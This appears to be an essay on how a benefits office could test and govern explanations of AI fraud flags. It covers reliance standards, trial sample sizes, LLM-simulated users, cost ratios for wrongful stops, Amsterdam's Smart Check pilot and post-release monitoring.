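*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues against judging reliance on AI advice by the outcome of each case. An AI might give the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower might repay while the other defaults. Following the advice would then count as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld propose calling reliance appropriate when the person could expect the AI to do better than she would.

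In the earlier benefits office example, the complete file picks out a group of 40 claims, of which 36 are wrong. A caseworker who stops all 40 wrongly stops four, but those four stops are not bad decisions given the file. If she stops a claim from the other group on a hunch and the claim turns out to be wrong, her stop was correct only by luck.

Fok and Weld's standard depends on what we assume the person knows. A caseworker who knows only that a system is usually better than she is should follow it, but perhaps not if she has also noticed that the payroll entry has no tax number. The standard is also based on who is more likely to be right, so it needs adjusting when one kind of error is worse than the other.

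The office can still use outcomes to compare explanations, because random assignment spreads good and bad luck evenly across large groups. But an individual caseworker may have had an unlucky set of claims, so the office should assess their decisions by what was known when they made them.

Fok and Weld regard overall performance as a better objective than either version of appropriate reliance. In one of their examples, two people rely on an AI equally well but get very different results. Both can always tell when the AI is right, and they solve the problem themselves when it's wrong. The AI is right 10% of the time. Alone, one person is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With the AI's help, they reach 82% and 55%.

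### How many judgements the trial needs

Chance could easily produce differences like those in the table. A standard formula gives the number of independent judgements needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) / d²

Here d is the difference in average cost per claim, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the cost in the two groups. The constants give the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level. Each decision costs 0, 1 or 3, and the variance is 0.57 with the flag alone, 0.61 with the two-sided explanation and 0.96 with the persuasive one.

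| Comparison with the flag alone | d | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided explanation (benefit) | 0.04 | about 5,800 |
| Persuasive explanation (harm) | 0.10 | about 1,200 |

A trial with 1,200 judgements per group would probably reveal the problem with the persuasive explanation, but it would have only about a one in four chance of confirming that the two-sided one helps. A trial that measured accuracy instead would seem to need far fewer judgements, because about 550 per group are enough to detect the rise from 82% to 88%. But a trial of that size has only about a 14% chance of confirming that the cost fell.

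Even 5,800 judgements are too few if each caseworker judges many claims, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each person judges m claims and the correlation between results from the same person is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 40 claims each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.95. The office would then need about 17,100 judgements from nearly 430 caseworkers in each group to confirm the benefit, and about 3,500 from 90 caseworkers to confirm the harm. The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged 309 participants across all groups.

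Decisions about the same claim also resemble each other. Johnson's analysis of decision times deals with both problems by giving each participant and each case its own baseline. Showing every caseworker both versions of the explanation would reduce the number of people needed, since each would serve as her own comparison, but what she learned from one version could affect how she used the other. Several offices with the same software could instead combine their caseworkers in one trial.

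### Ratings and predictions

Asking caseworkers whether they like an explanation is much easier than collecting thousands of decisions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations of charts, still measures how well people feel they understand and how much they say they trust what they see, but both can rise without decisions improving.

One reason to test people's understanding rather than rely on their own ratings of it is the illusion of explanatory depth: people tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. In experiments that Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002, people rated their understanding of devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. Their ratings fell after they tried to write a step-by-step explanation, and fell further after they were asked a question such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards.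 Researchers have since found the illusion with AI systems. In a study of a system that predicted whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, although both improved their predictions of the system's answers equally.

A caseworker who reads the Bellmoor paragraph may therefore sincerely say that she understands the flag. Testers would learn more by asking her how the flag could be wrong and which record would show the mistake. If she can't answer, she understands the flag less well than she thought.

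Stated trust is no better as a substitute. In Johnson's experiment, the group that over-relied more had the same median trust score as the other group. In Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment, an office that chose by trust would have picked the explanation that left people worse at catching errors. In that experiment, 65% of participants trusted the AI more when it listed the ingredients it had recognised than when it showed similar plates. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly only 48% of the time with the ingredients, compared with 63% with the similar plates.

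Another common test is to have people predict what the AI will decide. This can help check whether an explanation accurately describes the system, but it forces people to study the explanation, which they may not do when they have their own decision to make. Buçinca and colleagues ran this test on 183 other people, using the same plates. Predictions were 64% accurate with either kind of explanation, so the test did not reveal the difference that mattered when the AI was wrong. It also reversed people's preferences, and most now trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates. The main results of both experiments held when the researchers repeated them, but judging fat content is very different from judging a benefit claim.

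Asking participants to think aloud may cause a similar problem. When 11 people thought aloud while making their own decisions about the food, their preferences resembled those in the prediction test, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. The office should interview the caseworkers only after they have finished deciding.

### Language models as simulated users

A language model could stand in for the caseworkers and make 5,800 judgements overnight. Kalo and colleagues evaluated their chatbot with simulated users because they considered it infeasible to test with every type of real user. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to replicate a user study of explanations with language models. The models could reproduce most of the study's conclusions, though how closely they agreed with people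 varied by model.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for using models in place of participants. It compares how 14 models and the people in five earlier studies ranked the conditions. The average correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On the reliance task it was 0.67, and all 14 models had a positive correlation.

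That is better than guessing, but the reliance task had only three conditions to rank. Three items have six possible orders, and half of them have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct order. For six of the models, the 95% interval extended below zero. Kenny and colleagues also left a second reliance task out of their main results because the models did so well without advice that there was little room for improvement. This is a basic difficulty with simulating non-experts, since a model may already have the knowledge they lack. Kenny and colleagues recommend simulations as a complement to tests with people.

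Simulations do worse at estimating how much people rely on AI. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared models with people from an earlier study, who saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to use it or look the answer up. The most accurate of the four larger models misestimated how often people relied on the AI by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no differences would have given an error of only 4.6 points. All the models were small or old by current standards, so newer ones might do better.

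A close match between simulated and human results can mean very little when the human effect is small. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) re-examined GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments. The predictions matched the human results in 58 of 156 comparisons, allowing a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, but in 42 of those 58, a prediction of no effect would also have matched. Explanations improved accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations in Haag's meta-analysis, so a simulated caseworker that ignored them could pass the same test. In one of the paper's own tests, information about public opinion changed the beliefs of respondents simulated by a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, by only 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for people.

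Simulated users may also be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave more positive feedback, and that more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users. Lukassen and colleagues note that language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers and text from their own model family.

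The office can still use simulated caseworkers to find confusing instructions, check that the trial software records decisions correctly, and narrow twenty drafts of an explanation to three, but it can't count their decisions towards the 5,800.

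## Setting a pass mark and acting when an explanation fails

The benefits office has to set its pass mark before the trial begins, but regulations offer little guidance. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Transparent AI* that few regulations define a "sufficient" explanation and that most don't specify how to measure one.

### Three requirements

In the trial, 60 of every 100 flagged claims are right. The office could require the following:

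- Compared with the flag alone, the explanation saves at least 3 units of cost per 100 flagged claims.
- Caseworkers who see it stop no more than 8 of the 60 right claims (13.3%).
- The 13.3% limit also holds within each group of claimants that the office named in advance.

The minimum saving exists because explanations take time to read and money to maintain. Three units is about a fifth of the 14 that the best possible explanation could save. A minimum of 10 would probably rule out every explanation, given how little explanations have improved decisions in experiments.

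The limit on wrongful stops guards against over-reliance, and it is needed even when the average result is good. If an explanation helped caseworkers catch all 40 wrong claims but led them to stop 9 right ones, the cost would be 27, which is 3 less than with the flag alone, but three more households would wrongly lose their housing benefit. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was broken down. The improvement came from people following good advice more often. They rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

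The office also has to decide how certain it needs to be. Suppose 100 caseworkers see the two-sided explanation and judge 40 claims each, with the same correlation between one person's judgements as before. They stop 7 of every 60 right claims, but the 95% interval is 5.9 to 8.1, and its upper end is just over the limit. The estimated saving of 4 units is even less certain, with an interval from about −2 to 10 if the comparison group is the same size. It seems reasonable to be strict about harm and lenient about benefit, because wrongly approving a harmful explanation can lead to people losing their homes, while wrongly approving a useless one wastes reading time. The office could accept the best estimate of the saving but require the whole interval for wrongful stops to be under the limit. Under that rule, the result is inconclusive, and the office needs about 150 caseworkers in the group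 to settle it.

#### Which groups, and which error

Amsterdam's experience shows why the office should choose its measure for subgroups early. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
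|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Dutch applicants fare worse on the middle measure, and non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the other two. The city chose to equalise the top measure so that the burden of needless investigations would be spread evenly. When it adjusted the model, the gap on the middle measure grew. The bottom measure fits the benefits office best because it measures the risk to a claimant who has done nothing wrong.

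Suppose caseworkers with the two-sided explanation wrongly stop 20% of right claims from people whose names have several spellings. If these are a tenth of the right claims, the overall rate is still only 11.7%, so the failure is hard to see in the average. The trial has to include extra claims from such groups to measure their rates. The list of groups should be short, since an office that checks twenty will probably find one that looks bad by chance.

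### How the verdict depends on the cost of a wrongful stop

In all these error totals, stopping a right claim counts as three times as bad as paying a wrong one. If it counts as r times as bad instead, the total per 100 flagged claims in the three-group trial is 12 + 6r with the flag alone, 5 + 7r with the two-sided explanation and 4 + 12r with the persuasive one.

| | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 8 |
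|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 18 | 30 | 48 | 60 |
| Two-sided explanation | 12 | 26 | 47 | 61 |
| Persuasive explanation | 16 | 40 | 76 | 100 |
| Pay everyone | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The two-sided explanation beats the flag alone when r is below 7, but the persuasive one does so only when r is below 1.33. As *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains, an office that simply counts errors has in effect chosen r = 1. That office would conclude that the persuasive explanation helps.

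The two-sided explanation saves 7 − r, so with a minimum saving of 3 it passes only if r is 4 or less. The bottom row of the table shows why the pass mark should also require a total cost below that of not using the system. At r = 6, the two-sided explanation is slightly better than the flag alone, but the office would do better still by ignoring its flags and paying everyone.

These formulas assume that caseworkers would behave as they did in the trial, where they were told that a wrongful stop was three times as bad. If they had been told it was six times as bad, they should have stopped a payment only when at least 86% sure, and might have stopped fewer. The table is a reasonable guide when r is close to 3, but an office that settles on 6 needs a new trial.

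Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, faced a similar choice with donated kidneys. Offering a kidney outside the normal waiting-list order may save it from going to waste, but passes over patients with higher priority. They counted a needless departure from the list as half as bad as following the list for a hard-to-place kidney, and also plotted their models' results for a range of other ratios. The benefits office could likewise publish results for a range of r values, so that anyone who disagrees with its r can look up the result for their own.

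### Who should choose the ratio

The official who sets r is unlikely to have claimed housing benefit recently and may be a poor judge of what claimants want. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people in the US and UK to choose between a public servant and a faster AI that wrongly rejected more claims. On average, Americans accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and Britons accepted 5. In both countries, claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale.

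Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants were, by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, where the researchers paid for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant didn't detectably help. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views almost exactly. These gaps are modest, and a trade between speed and accuracy doesn't give a value for r. But they are a good reason to ask claimants directly, and separately from the general public, whose average would mostly reflect people who never claim.

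*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) points out that the people who decide whether to use a system respond to press coverage and lawsuits as well as to the interests of those it is meant to benefit. An official who fears headlines about benefit fraud has a reason to pick a low r. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) includes the harm a person could suffer among its criteria for whom to consult, which would put claimants near the top.

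People who are consulted about a system may still have no power to stop it. Amsterdam presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the council's objections led the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment, calling it "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. The project's manager doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal.

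A claimants' panel would have more influence if it named its own r before the trial and the office applied the pass mark at both values. If the result is the same at both, the panel and the official don't need to agree on r. If the official chooses 3 and the panel chooses 6, the two-sided explanation passes at one value and fails at the other, and the official should have to explain publicly why her value prevails. The panel wouldn't necessarily choose a very high r, because claimants often have to repay overpayments. Amsterdam hoped that catching errors early would spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

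### Responses to a failed test

The persuasive explanation fails outright, and the simplest response is to withhold it. Marusich and colleagues found that fewer people outperformed the AI when they read persuasive rationales than when they saw only its prediction. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone and 48.8% of the time with a prediction and an explanation. Adding the explanation did not improve accuracy over the prediction alone, although confidence rose. Claimants keep any right they have to a good explanation, even when a bad one is withheld from caseworkers.

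If the explanation fails only for some claims, the office can **restrict the system to cases that users can check**. For example, it might allow flags to support a stop only where the claimant's own bank statements show the wages. People may lose faith in a system that often gives no advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that experts whose AI abstained on some questions kept accepting its advice, while those who got advice every time gradually accepted less. Non-experts seemed to accept less after abstentions, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The AI's advice was acceptable even when it differed from a good first answer, so the experiment can't show whether abstaining helps people reject bad advice.

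**Referring a case to an expert** makes sense when the expert's time costs less than the likely mistake. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) describes such a rule for medical diagnosis, in which the system decides alone below one threshold and above another, and refers the cases in between. If a specialist's review costs 0.4 and always finds the truth, it costs less on average than either paying or stopping the claim when the probability that the claim is wrong is between 40% and 87%. The Bellmoor claim, at 54% at most, falls in that band if the missing tax number is the only doubt. The band is narrower if specialists also make mistakes.

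**A simpler model** may lose less accuracy than its developers fear. For the kidneys, a single decision tree was right 78.8% of the time and the most complex model 81.5%. Pollack and colleagues then combined the tree with a set of short rules, and used the combination only when the uncertainty in a prediction couldn't change the best action. It decided 93.5% of cases. The rest went to the complex model as a stand-in for human review, so the study doesn't show how well experts would handle them.

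Simple models are harder to build for text and images, so the benefits office couldn't easily replace its document reader with one. A simpler risk model also wouldn't correct a wrong link made by the record matcher. Smart Check failed even though it was a deliberately readable model with 15 inputs.

**Outcome feedback** on practice claims is suitable when an explanation contains the right information but caseworkers misread it. It costs little if the office already has a set of investigated claims. The evidence for it is only correlational, so the office has to repeat the trial afterwards.

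The remaining option is **not to deploy**. Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check in 2023. The model was meant to flag fewer people than the old process but flagged more, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants.

A data scientist who had worked on the model objected that stopping was also a decision, because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whose errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. He is right that an office should judge a system against what it would otherwise do. But Smart Check hadn't outperformed the caseworkers, so their errors are a reason to improve their work and only a weak reason to keep the model. One council member thought the money could have paid for more staff to contact people personally.

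### What to monitor after release

A system that passes its tests can still fail in use. Before the pilot, Amsterdam had reweighted Smart Check's training data until the model wrongly flagged people of Western and non-Western nationality about equally often. The city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model judged applications better than staff did and treated almost all groups more equally. In live use, the nationality bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also suspects the threshold for a flag was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

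According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. The benefits office can avoid this by telling caseworkers that it will mix old, fully investigated claims into their queues, then showing some caseworkers the explanation and others only the flag. This comparison harms no claimant. The office should also keep investigating random samples of live flagged claims and count wrongful stops in each named group.

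The office also needs to monitor the share of flagged claims that are wrong. With the two-sided explanation, caseworkers stop 87.5% of wrong claims and 11.7% of right ones. If those rates hold but the share of wrong claims falls from 40% to 25%, the cost is about 29 per 100 claims, compared with 25 for paying everyone. Paying everyone costs less once the share falls below about 29%, even if the explanation and the caseworkers have not got any worse. The office could set a warning level of 33%, slightly above this break-even point.

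Some events should trigger a new test without waiting for the figures:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A supplier changes the language model or the wording | Checks that the text is true, then a user trial if the content or emphasis has changed |
| A supplier changes the matcher or risk model | All checks and the user trial |
| The benefit rules or the official value of r change | The cost calculation and the user trial |
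| Wrongful stops exceed the limit in any named group | An investigation of the cause, with no stops in that group meanwhile |

### Whether people need explanations of individual outputs

Some philosophers and lawyers think this effort is misdirected. One view is that a system that has proved accurate needs no explanation. Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time and can't explain its diagnoses, and a physician who can explain theirs but is wrong 15% of the time. Among 1,000 patients, choosing the physician means 130 more wrong diagnoses, and an explanation is little comfort to those patients. Even so, they expect most people to hesitate over the tool. Buijsman describes the philosopher London's version of the argument, which is that medicine has often used treatments without knowing why they work, so demanding more of AI can harm patients.

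The better versions require more than a high test score. Durán and Jongsma say a reliable system must also use information that experts have reason to think relevant. A program that predicted criminality from faces would fail this condition however well it scored. Krishnan adds that auditors can find discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, without understanding the model. Amsterdam's experience supports this, since the city and the journalists found Smart Check's biases by counting wrongful flags.

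Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further than Górski and argue that people need a justification of the decision rather than an account of how the system reached it. They compare this to an appeal, in which the judge reviews the trial judge's stated reasons, not her real motives. A patient placed low on a kidney waiting list needs to know whether the ranking is defensible given patients' needs and chances of survival. Approximations such as SHAP can't show this, and the paper argues that they don't reveal the model's real workings either. Understanding the system isn't enough, because a patient who learned that a transparent algorithm had cut his chances for driving a red sports car would rightly trust it less. They would require justifications for sensitive decisions about scarce resources, offer them on request for less serious ones, and not expect them for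 each automated trade on a stock market.

One argument for explaining individual outputs is that people can fail to benefit from accurate advice. In an experiment Buijsman describes, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. Its accuracy didn't help them because they couldn't tell when to prefer its judgement to theirs. In another experiment, people who got only a chatbot's answers relied on it more than those who also got explanations, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse. Professionals also have to account for their decisions. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* notes that UK clinicians have legal and professional duties to be open with patients after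 harm, which is harder if they can't say what an alert was based on.

One objection is that today's explanations rarely solve this problem. In the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI*, McCradden warns that heatmaps and listed reasons may lead clinicians to make worse decisions when the AI is wrong. She and Stedman argue that clinicians decide reasonably when they weigh the AI's output alongside all the other evidence about a patient. Buijsman accepts that common explanation methods have shown little benefit, but replies that they also failed to help people predict the system's behaviour, so the studies didn't test what real understanding would do. That is fair, but his argument then depends partly on whether better explanations would help. He can also cite a few studies in which explanations designed to make an answer easier to check reduced over-reliance.

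Much of the disagreement depends on whether the decision maker has information that the system lacks. A patient who can't interpret her own laboratory results may do best with a well-tested recommendation. The caseworker, by contrast, might be able to work out whose wages these are from the address on the payroll entry, but she can't do so from the success rate of similar flags, which is 27 in 50.

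A justification has a similar gap. The rule that claimants must declare their wages would justify stopping the payment if the wages were hers. The appeals judge can concentrate on reasons because a trial court has already established the facts, but at the benefits office the facts are still in doubt.

Buijsman's own solution is to give the AI a job in which the final decision doesn't depend on explaining its output. One system for suspected sepsis suggests tests that would reduce the uncertainty, and doctors then decide from test results they understand. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI read the images independently, and further examination followed if either suspected cancer. The benefits office could similarly use its flags as a reason to ask for a payslip. Any decision to stop benefits would then rest on the payslip, which the caseworker can read and the claimant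 can dispute.
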